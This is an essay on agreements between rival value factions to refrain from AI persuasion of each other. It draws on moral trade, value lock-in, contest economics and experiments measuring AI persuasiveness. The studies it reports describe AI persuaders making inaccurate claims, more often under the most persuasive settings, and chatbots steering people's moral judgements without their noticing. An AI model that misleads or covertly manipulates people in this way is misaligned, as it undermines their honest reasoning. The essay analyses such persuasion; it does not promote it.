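# Agreements Between Rival Value Factions Not to Use AI Persuasion on Each Other

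## Moral trade, AI persuasion and the idea of a restraint agreement

In a restraint agreement, rival factions agree not to use specified kinds of AI persuasion on each other's members. AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, value or do through communication. It ranges from a long private conversation with a chatbot to a million messages, each tailored to a different reader. A faction is a group whose members can act together and share values that another group rejects.

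In a hypothetical example, a faction called the Conservers wants other star systems left untouched, and a rival faction called the Settlers wants them inhabited. Each holds half of the influence over how humanity will use those star systems. Influence is proportional to membership, so if a tenth of the Conservers joined the Settlers, the Settlers' share would rise from 50 to 55 percent. Each faction has AI systems it can use to persuade the other's members.

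The two factions could use AI to try to convert each other. That would start a contest, in which rivals spend resources to win shares of a fixed prize, here people's allegiance. If the two campaigns are about equally good, both factions end up roughly where they began but with fewer resources, and with members whose convictions were partly shaped by a rival's AI.

The Settlers and the Conservers could trade instead. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe nearly the same situation in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, which studies the arrival of very advanced AI. In their example, some groups might want star systems with rocky planets they can live on, while others might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of the cosmos. If the Settlers take the habitable planets and the Conservers take the beautiful regions, each may do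 better by its own standards than under an even split.

The factions could instead agree to leave each other's convictions alone, which is the restraint agreement. It would most obviously ban manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it, though a nervous faction might also want protection from honest argument of superhuman skill. Restraint is compatible with trade, and trade may even depend on it. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, the result of bargaining varies with each party's power. If the Settlers converted a third of the Conservers just before the talks, they would begin negotiating with two thirds of the influence.

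*Gains from trade through compromise*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar rivalry between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate the ones full of suffering. They race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and the winner imposes its values on everything within reach. Each side has an even chance of winning, and each rates winning at 100 and losing at 0. The race is therefore worth 50 to each, and any settlement that both rate above 50 is better. The Conservers and Settlers face an added complication because they are competing over people, who may reason better or worse about what is valuable after two AI campaigns have tried to persuade them.

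### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduces the general idea with an example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities, but he thinks animals do not matter morally, and he eats meat most of the time because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how they are keeping up.

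Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in exchange for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Neither has changed the other's mind. Persuasion would have tried to change Paul's belief that animals do not count, whereas the trade changes only what he eats.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. This excludes some deals between good causes. If one charity gives another a car in return for help with its website, both may think the world is better for it, but the swap works because they need different things, and they could have made it even if their values were identical.

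He then distinguishes pure moral trades, in which both parties view the result as morally superior, from mixed ones, which include every other case. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would gain morally and the stranger would gain money. Her deal with Paul is technically pure, although both also make a small personal sacrifice. A restraint agreement could be either. It is pure if the Conservers and Settlers sign because each thinks it will make the future better. It is mixed if the Settlers' leaders sign mainly to keep their jobs, which they would lose if their members deserted.

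Parties that directly oppose each other on one issue can still trade if they agree about something else. In Ord's example, a supporter and an opponent of gun control both give the money they would have spent campaigning to a charity they both like. This condition is the hard one for the Conservers and Settlers to meet. If each cared only about its share of the stars, every gain for one would be a loss for the other, and there would be little to trade. They need something else that both want, such as the resources they would save or members who can still reason clearly.

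Ord also gives each option two numbers, which measure how choiceworthy it is on each party's moral view. The default is what happens if the parties make no deal, and a party that is free to refuse will accept only options that it ranks at least as high as the default. For a restraint agreement, the default is an open contest in which both factions use AI persuasion, so each must compare that with a world in which neither does. The Settlers might most prefer a world in which only they persuade, but the Conservers would never agree to that.

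Ord acknowledges that a moral trade is only guaranteed to make things better in the view of the people who make it. A restraint agreement would also affect people who never signed it, including undecided people and members of either faction who would have been glad to hear the other side's best case. Ord also worries about bad incentives. A person with no moral concern for animals could take up meat-eating just to be paid for giving it up. Similarly, a faction might build persuasion systems it had no other use for, so that it could offer to give them up. Ord's answer is that people would stop offering moral trades in an area if they came to believe that the offers did harm overall. That may not be enough for persuasion systems, because a faction would still have them after the offers stopped.

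### Two kinds of trust

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised. Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats, and he cannot see her bank account. Ord suggests that the parties check on each other from time to time, for instance by asking for donation receipts, or that each put money in escrow and forfeit it for cheating. He compares an unchecked deal to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both are honest. Such checks turn the deal into a repeated game of unknown length, which gives a party that expects enough further rounds a reason to stay honest.

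A restraint agreement is hard to verify because keeping it leaves no evidence. The Conservers would have to make sure that no Settler system was trying to persuade people in millions of private conversations.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria's payment did nothing for animals. Ord thinks this problem is harder than the first. Contract law doesn't help, and a long agreement makes the problem worse, because nobody can know what Paul would have been eating ten years later without the deal. In the factions' case, the Settlers may not have planned a campaign, or may not have had a system good enough to run one. Either way, the Conservers would have given up their own campaign for nothing.

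The two kinds of trust can conflict here, though Ord does not discuss this because persuasion is not his subject. He notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would mostly think it right to break a deal if nobody enforces it and breaking it would not harm their reputation. A party that believes breaking promises is always wrong is a safer partner. But people that strict about promises are often strict about manipulation too, and a faction that would never manipulate anyone gives up nothing by promising not to. So the Conservers can be most confident in the Settlers' promise when it changes the Settlers' behavior least. The Conservers might still want it in writing, since the Settlers' scruples could weaken once the stars are at stake.

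### The long reflection and lock-in

Both factions might prefer to put off the decision until people have thought about it much longer. A long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible choices. MacAskill described the long reflection in 2018 interviews, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord made it a stage in humanity's development in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is ultimately of value, without settling other stars in the meantime. He said that for a civilisation that may last billions of years, this is like an individual spending a few minutes choosing a career.

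Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years, according to the EA Forum's reference entry, *Long reflection*. The entry also records the main criticism, that making humanity safe would require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of minds, the same decisions that people were supposed to reflect on first. The Conservers have particular reason to worry about this, because if safety turned out to require colonies around other stars, the Settlers would have won before the debate began.

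Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions can no longer change. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adopts a looser definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and far less uncertain afterwards. This has the advantage of covering rulers who could change course but never will.

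MacAskill thinks events within the lifetime of people now alive are reasonably likely to have effects of this kind. He describes several ways this could happen. A dominant power could write a constitution, have an AGI enforce it, and keep copies of the original system to check that later versions have not drifted. Leaders could live indefinitely. People could edit their own minds, and a zealot might choose to hold beliefs that no evidence can change.

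The route that bears most directly on the Conservers and Settlers is the allocation of star systems. If a system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds it first can keep it, so the first distribution, whether by first arrival, auction or some fairer rule, would shape everything that followed. The allocation could happen early. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would power small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

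He does not work out what this means for persuasion campaigns, but it follows easily. Suppose the Settlers convert a tenth of the Conservers, and the converts drift back to their old view within six months. In ordinary politics this would matter little, because the shares would return to 50-50 before the next vote or the one after. But if the stars are allocated within those six months, the Settlers take 55 percent and keep it even after the converts change their minds back. A conversion that lasts only until the decision counts as much as a lifelong conviction, so methods too shallow to matter in normal times become worth using. The other side also has no later round in which to respond. Victoria and Paul had a reason to be honest because they dealt with each other repeatedly, but for the factions that reason weakens as the last round approaches.

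It is harder to prepare for this without knowing which round will be the last. MacAskill suspects that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the means to keep control permanently, because a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. A restraint agreement that starts only when lock-in is clearly near would therefore probably start too late.

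The economist Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in would be permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This hardly changes the stakes for the two factions, since a billion years of the wrong policy would still be very bad.

### Where the proposal comes from

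The suggestion that people make such agreements goes back at least to 2021, when Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend), asked how people could keep their thinking about values separate from their competition for power. He suggested that two people who deliberate together might agree to avoid some kinds of manipulation, and that a whole society could adopt the same norm or divide into communities with their own agreements. He thought it might be wise to do this fairly early if people were starting to suspect one another. He offered this as one possible approach to a problem he doubted had any clean answer, and he did not draft any terms.

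Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about the philosophical difficulties of AI, replied that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying how to make and enforce agreements like these, including how to define manipulation, but that as far as he could tell almost nobody was.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for such an agreement. The closest is probably a passage in Forethought's essay on path-dependence about treaties that AGI systems would enforce. Two countries would align all their military and law-enforcement AI with the text of a treaty, and each could verify that the other had done so. MacAskill's aim there is to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict, and the essay contains no treaty on persuasion. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, as Hanson reads it, he wants a central power strong enough to stop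 change for a while and to limit competition between values. That goes further than a restraint agreement, which the rivals would enter voluntarily.

Whether the Conservers and Settlers should sign depends first on how strongly AI systems can persuade, because a promise to give up a weak tool achieves little. It also depends on whether the faction that expects to win the contest would still gain by calling it off, and on whether anyone can word the promise to stop manipulation without stopping argument. The factions may owe each other this restraint even without a deal, which would change the deal's purpose. They need to know whether either could catch the other cheating, how past rivals behaved after making similar promises, and whether a long reflection would go better under such an agreement or would lose necessary arguments.

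## How strongly AI systems persuade

How much the factions give up depends on how persuasive their AI systems are, which researchers have measured mostly on everyday political questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the toughest comparison with human persuaders. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and several universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. It preregistered all four, fixing its methods before collecting any data.

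### AI against skilled humans

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

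The AI persuaders, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, raised agreement by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did, and every group of humans raised it by less than the AI persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
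| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the ten proposals and had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours to research them. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The largest individual effect was 9.9 points, by a debater.

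The team then tried two ways to close the gap. It gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

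The second way was to make the AI slower and its answers shorter. Without limits, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. A restraint agreement might therefore limit speed and length instead of banning AI persuasion outright.

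The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to get people to donate to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, but the participants gave up money, which a survey answer doesn't require.

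### Opinions, votes and advertising

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The average shift in opinion was 9.4 points. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. The paper estimates that an AI with every persuasive feature maximized would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

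A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. A model built with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. The team also paired a small open model that can run on a laptop with a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. So the Conservers couldn't assume that the Settlers lacked a persuasive AI system just because the Settlers had little money.

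Tailoring messages to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found the same for interactive messages, but the larger British study found otherwise.

Votes are harder to move than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for one of two candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, the AI that supported Kamala Harris raised the share who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the AI that supported Donald Trump raised his share by 1.4. In Canada in 2025, the figures were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. In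 Massachusetts, the AI shifted support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by double digits on a 100-point scale.

The American experiment also found that the AIs raised how likely their own candidate's supporters said they were to vote by about 2.5 points, and left the other side's turnout unchanged. A faction could therefore still use AI persuasion to make its own members more active under an agreement that only bans using it on the rival's members.

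Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive AI is than ordinary campaigning. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and concluded that AI works on a different scale. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study behind the American result, was more modest, telling Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

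One referee in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) wanted the claim toned down, arguing that the effects would look much like those of earlier human campaigns once the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes. But such a correction changes how confident one can be that an effect exists, not the effect's estimated size. In the published supplement, the main shifts in vote choice remain statistically significant after correction.

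The evidence that AI beats advertising per conversation is good, but none of these studies compared whole campaigns. An advertisement can reach people who never asked for it, while a conversation with an AI requires someone willing to exchange several rounds of messages. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) accept that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more for mass persuasion.

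### Facts, true and false

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to persuade in different ways, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's own moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the team slowed it down. The number of claims accounted for almost 90 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, both human and AI.

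*Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI that was trying to persuade. Only the AI that had to persuade without evidence did clearly worse.

The claims were often wrong, though. Automated checks, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 study as accurate. The settings that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the team told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, the AIs supporting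 right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting their opponents.

False claims don't seem to make AI more persuasive. When the British team told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Participants in the 2026 experiments were also bad at noticing errors, and whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A promise to tell the truth would therefore probably reduce the Settlers' persuasive power only slightly, as long as they could still make true claims at the same rate.

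It is less clear that this mechanism works on values. Suppose one Conserver opposes settlement because she believes it would destroy alien microbes, and another because she thinks an untouched planet is valuable in itself. The first might change her mind if she learned that there were no microbes. Even many facts about habitable planets would give the second much less reason to change hers.

### How long the effects last

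Most of the effect fades, but some lasts for months. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found about a third left after 41 days. The longest follow-up is from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their expert comparison. Among the 2,782 people who rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

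The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it helps address the common doubt that participants only say what they think the researchers want to hear. Participants doing that would have little reason to keep saying it half a year later.

About a seventh of the original shift therefore remained. This fading would matter little to a faction that talked to people in the week before an irreversible decision, as with the Conservers who drift back only after the allocation.

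### Experiments on moral judgements

Two smaller studies tested moral judgements directly. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. The researchers had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two chatbots. Causing harm would do more good overall in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half. Comparing a person's answers across the two halves gives separate scores for how strongly they reject harm itself and how much they judge by results.

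Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other score unchanged. When people judged the same dilemmas alone two weeks later, the shifts remained but were smaller. The difference between the two groups had shrunk by about two fifths on the deontological score and a quarter on the utilitarian one, but the researchers describe this decay as slight. Some people may have remembered their previous answers, although the researchers chose the two-week gap partly to limit this.

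In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots, or answered them alone, and then said how they would vote on 11 policies the chatbots had never mentioned, including ones on abortion rights, gun restrictions and government surveillance. A statistical analysis linked the deontological chatbot's effect on people's moral scores to lower stated support for all 11 policies. The researchers' explanation is that people who worry more about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. If this holds up, the Conservers could gain ground by discussing ethics in general, without mentioning the stars.

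In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above five and for a stricter one if it was below. Average ratings that started at 3.2 rose to 4.4, and those that started at 7.5 fell to about 7.0. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, both shifts had lasted and, if anything, grown. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that talked about other things, so they probably didn't notice that it was steering them.

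The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The comparison ratings averaged about 5.5, too close to the middle to show much of this drift. The researchers say that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even if the effect is entirely real, each group's average rating stayed on the same side of the scale, and people's views on the right punishment hardly changed. Rating nepotism half a point less harshly is also a much smaller change than giving up a conviction about what humanity should do with the galaxy.

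### When both sides use AI

In an open contest, a member of either faction would hear from two AIs, but none of these experiments had one person talk to AIs that argued for opposite sides of the same question. Lin et al. and Lyu et al. both built AIs for opposite sides, but each participant talked to only one. So these experiments did not test the assumption that two equally good campaigns cancel out.

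The evidence suggests a few reasons why equally good campaigns might not cancel out, including timing. Suppose a Conserver AI talks to a wavering Settler eight months before the star systems are allocated, and a Settler AI talks to him the day before. If opposing effects simply add up, the figures from the 2026 follow-up imply that about 1.9 points of the first conversation's effect would remain, compared with 12.9 points from the second. He would end up about 11 points closer to the Settlers.

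Lyu and colleagues' first experiment suggests that hearing both the utilitarian and the deontological chatbot might strengthen both moral tendencies, leaving people more torn instead of back where they started. Their second experiment makes this less likely, because the deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores compared with those of people who had answered alone.

The factions might also not be equally matched. Because a model's later training affects its persuasiveness so much, the side with the better training method could have an advantage of several points. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides have the best systems, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

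### Doubts about the laboratory

All the conversations with human persuaders took place in writing, which suits an AI better than a canvasser, who usually works face to face. The canvassers also couldn't paste in prepared answers, because the team had disabled pasting for everyone. The researchers reply that campaigns already send billions of text messages, and that other studies have found only a small advantage for video over text. It is still unclear how well the AI would do against a good speaker in the same room. The study also compared the AI only with strangers. A Conserver would hear the Settlers' arguments from an AI and the replies from friends she has known for years, and the researchers say that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already trust.

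The participants were also paid volunteers. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead held among people in their first session and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. But none of those subgroups consisted of people who would refuse to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a faction's most committed members may be the ones who would refuse. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the voting study, add that outside the laboratory many messages compete for attention and people can ignore them.

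It also matters whether people know what the AI is trying to do. Participants in the voting experiments knew, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and the AI still shifted their views. In the conspiracy experiment, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on policy issues in which the same kind of disclosure reduced persuasion by a quarter of a standard deviation and made the chatbot seem more manipulative. Merely labelling it as an AI made almost no difference. Perhaps the results differ because people who learn of a persuader's purpose discount opinions more readily than evidence. Either way, a Conserver who knew that she was talking to the Settlers' AI would probably be somewhat harder to persuade, which gives the Settlers a reason to hide who runs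 it.

### From a shifted opinion to a converted member

None of these studies tried to convert a member of an organised group to its rival's values. The result that looks most like conversion comes from the 2026 British experiments. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. But some of these opponents were only mildly opposed, the debaters had picked proposals they thought would be easy to argue for, and participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation.

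The evidence is consistent with widely different outcomes for the two factions. Suppose the Settlers' AI talks once to every Conserver, the Conservers do nothing, and the allocation follows immediately. If Conservers are as hard to persuade as American voters choosing a president, about 2 percent of them switch sides, and the Settlers' share of influence rises from 50 to 51 percent. If they are as easy to persuade as British opponents of an ordinary policy proposal, nearly half of them switch, and the share rises to 74 percent.

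A committed faction should be closer to the first case. Its members have thought about the question and have friends and a reputation within the group. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But most people have never considered how humanity should use other star systems, so the question is more like the psychedelics measure in Massachusetts than a presidential race. A faction that formed last year, whose members joined because of one or two arguments, might lose many of them to a persuasive AI.

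Better models could raise these figures, although Hackenburg and colleagues caution in their 2025 paper that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone's views will shift. Repetition is probably the larger unknown. Almost every figure here comes from a single conversation on a given issue, while a faction seeking converts could talk to the same person every day for a year. The 2026 paper lists the effect of repetition among the open questions. Repeated conversations might add to one another, only stop the effect from fading, or make people stop listening.

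## When both factions gain from restraint

Ord's gun control example is the closest published model of a restraint agreement. While Congress debates a gun control bill, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes it, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out, and that both of them also like Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity. Each would still rather give their own $1,000 to their side of the campaign than to Oxfam. But both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side, so they agree to give to Oxfam instead.

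The gifts don't have to be equal. If Christopher's charity were twice as effective, he could cancel Rebecca's gift with half as much money. If instead he had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and he would still give $9,000 to his own side. The Conservers and Settlers could likewise call off their campaigns and put the resources into something both want, such as protecting Earth from asteroids.

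Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge tried this with political money. It offered to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to charity. It closed before any trade took place, and Ord presumes the reason was unresolved legal questions about political donations.

### Whether restraint is moral trade

Ord's definition of moral trade requires that the parties' moral differences make the trade possible, and a restraint agreement may not fit. Two soft-drink companies that advertise heavily just to hold on to their customers would also gain if both cut back, even if they had no moral disagreement, so rivalry seems to be enough to make such an agreement possible.

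One way to check whether a restraint agreement is a moral trade is to imagine that both sides had the same values. The two charities could still have swapped a car for a website, which is why Ord doesn't count their deal. The Conservers and Settlers would have nothing to fight over, and so no reason to agree to restraint. Their moral disagreement makes their agreement possible, just as the companies' separate profits make theirs possible. The agreement also has the same structure as Rebecca and Christopher's deal, which Ord counts as a moral gain for both sides, so it qualifies as a moral trade.

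The agreement is still an odd kind of moral trade. Victoria and Paul gain from their disagreement because each gives up something that matters more to the other, whereas the Conservers and Settlers only limit what they lose from theirs. Selfish rivals can limit their losses in the same way, so the economics of selfish rivalry applies to the two factions almost unchanged.

### A contest in numbers

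Economists usually model such rivalries with a formula from Gordon Tullock, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Corchón's first example in his survey, *The theory of contests*, is two parties buying political advertising. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2020) point out in *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* that the formula can also describe shares of a prize that the rivals divide. That reading suits star systems better. None of these economists writes about AI persuasion, so applying the formula to the two factions is only an illustration.

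Let the prize, all the influence over how humanity uses the stars, be worth 100. The Conservers spend x on persuasion and the Settlers spend y, measured so that spending 1 is as bad for a faction as losing 1 percent of the prize. The Conservers' campaign has effectiveness a and the Settlers' has b. The Conservers' share is then 100ax/(ax + by), and their net result is that share minus x.

Each faction keeps spending until one more unit would win exactly one more unit of the prize. The Conservers reach that point when 100aby/(ax + by)² = 1, and the Settlers reach it when 100abx/(ax + by)² = 1. Both equations hold only if x = y, so the factions spend the same amount even if one campaign is much more effective. Each spends 100ab/(a + b)². The Conservers get 100a/(a + b) of the prize and keep 100a²/(a + b)² after subtracting their spending.

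| Conservers' effectiveness against Settlers' | Each faction spends | Shares (Conservers, Settlers) | Net results (Conservers, Settlers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25 | 50, 50 | 25, 25 |
| 2 to 1 | 22.2 | 66.7, 33.3 | 44.4, 11.1 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.75 | 75, 25 | 56.25, 6.25 |
| 10 to 1 | 8.3 | 90.9, 9.1 | 82.6, 0.8 |

Under restraint, each faction keeps the half it started with and spends nothing, so it nets 50. Equal factions would double their result by signing. With a 2 to 1 advantage, the Conservers would win two thirds of the stars in a contest but still do worse than under restraint, because they would spend 22.2 on the campaign. With a 3 to 1 advantage, they do better by fighting, so they refuse to sign.

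The stronger side prefers the contest to restraint once its advantage passes 1 + √2, or about 2.41 to 1. Corchón derives this threshold for rivals who are equally effective but value the prize differently, and the arithmetic is the same for rivals who are unequally effective.

Strength and motivation can make up for each other. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a rival's strength, meaning how much its effort achieves, from its motivation, meaning how much it values the prize. If the Settlers would give up three times as much as the Conservers for the same stars, they would spend three times as much, which could make up for an AI system only a third as effective. The 2.41 threshold therefore applies to strength multiplied by motivation, so a faction with a mediocre AI system and fanatical members might be the one that refuses to sign.

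The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of which side of the threshold two real factions might be on. Per conversation, the AI moved opinion about 1.6 times as far as elite debaters did and 2.7 times as far as random online workers did. The gap between two good AI systems is usually smaller. Even the extra selection step that brought a small open model level with GPT-4o improved it by only about half. So two factions that both have good AI would probably be below the threshold of 2.41 to 1, where both gain from restraint. But the model defines effectiveness per unit spent, and a conversation with an AI costs far less than one with a canvasser, so if only one faction has AI, the ratio would probably be far above the threshold.

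### Paying the stronger side

The Conservers' refusal at 3 to 1 need not be final, because the Settlers could compensate them. Compared with fighting, restraint would leave the Conservers 6.25 worse off and the Settlers 43.75 better off, a combined gain of 37.5. Any transfer between 6.25 and 43.75 from the Settlers to the Conservers would therefore make both better off than fighting. The transfer could be in star systems. If the agreement gave the Conservers 60 percent and the Settlers 40, both would prefer it to the contest.

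Ord recommends side payments of this kind when two people can't agree on which of their projects to work on together. To keep the trade purely moral, he suggests that the person whose project they choose redirect some of their charitable giving to a cause the other prefers. The Settlers could similarly fund something they merely tolerate but the Conservers value, such as a telescope for studying untouched planets.

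The range from 6.25 to 43.75 leaves a lot to bargain over. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from trade through compromise* argues that compromises will tend to follow each side's chance of winning, whether or not anyone considers that fair. The contest model gives the same answer if the factions split the savings equally. At 3 to 1, half of the savings is 18.75, which takes the Conservers from 56.25 to 75 and the Settlers from 6.25 to 25. These are the same shares the contest would have produced, but neither faction spends anything on the contest. The same is true at every ratio.

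Setting shares according to strength would raise Ord's worry about bad incentives, though. A faction that tripled its effectiveness before the talks would raise its share from 50 to 75. The two factions would then compete to build persuaders instead of using them, and lose some of the savings. An agreement that bases shares on strength should therefore also limit development, or fix the shares before the factions invest.

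It also matters whether the stronger side is asking for compensation or making a threat. In the Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a threat as a commitment to make the world worse by the other party's standards unless that party gives something up. They worry that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who do. At 3 to 1 the Conservers would do better campaigning than accepting an even split, so a payment of 6.25 only makes up their loss. If the factions were equal and the Conservers demanded 6.25 to call off their campaign, they would be threatening a campaign in which they would lose 25 as well.

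*Side-payments and the costs of conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player could offer the other money to avoid a costly conflict. In theory, if offers are binding, proposers should make offers that strongly favor themselves and responders should accept them. Binding offers reduced conflict, but 30 percent of responders rejected them, so people sometimes turn down a deal that would leave them better off. If offers are not binding, the theory predicts that nobody will offer anything and that conflict will always follow. The Settlers should therefore not expect the Conservers to stop campaigning in return for a non-binding promise of planets later.

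### When each side thinks its own arguments are better

So far we have assumed that both factions know how strong they are. In a footnote, Ord considers what happens when Rebecca and Christopher each believe that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then thinks that giving $1,000 to each campaign is worth $500 to their own, since the rival's money undoes only half the good theirs does. If they trade, Oxfam gets $2,000 instead, so each should accept if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

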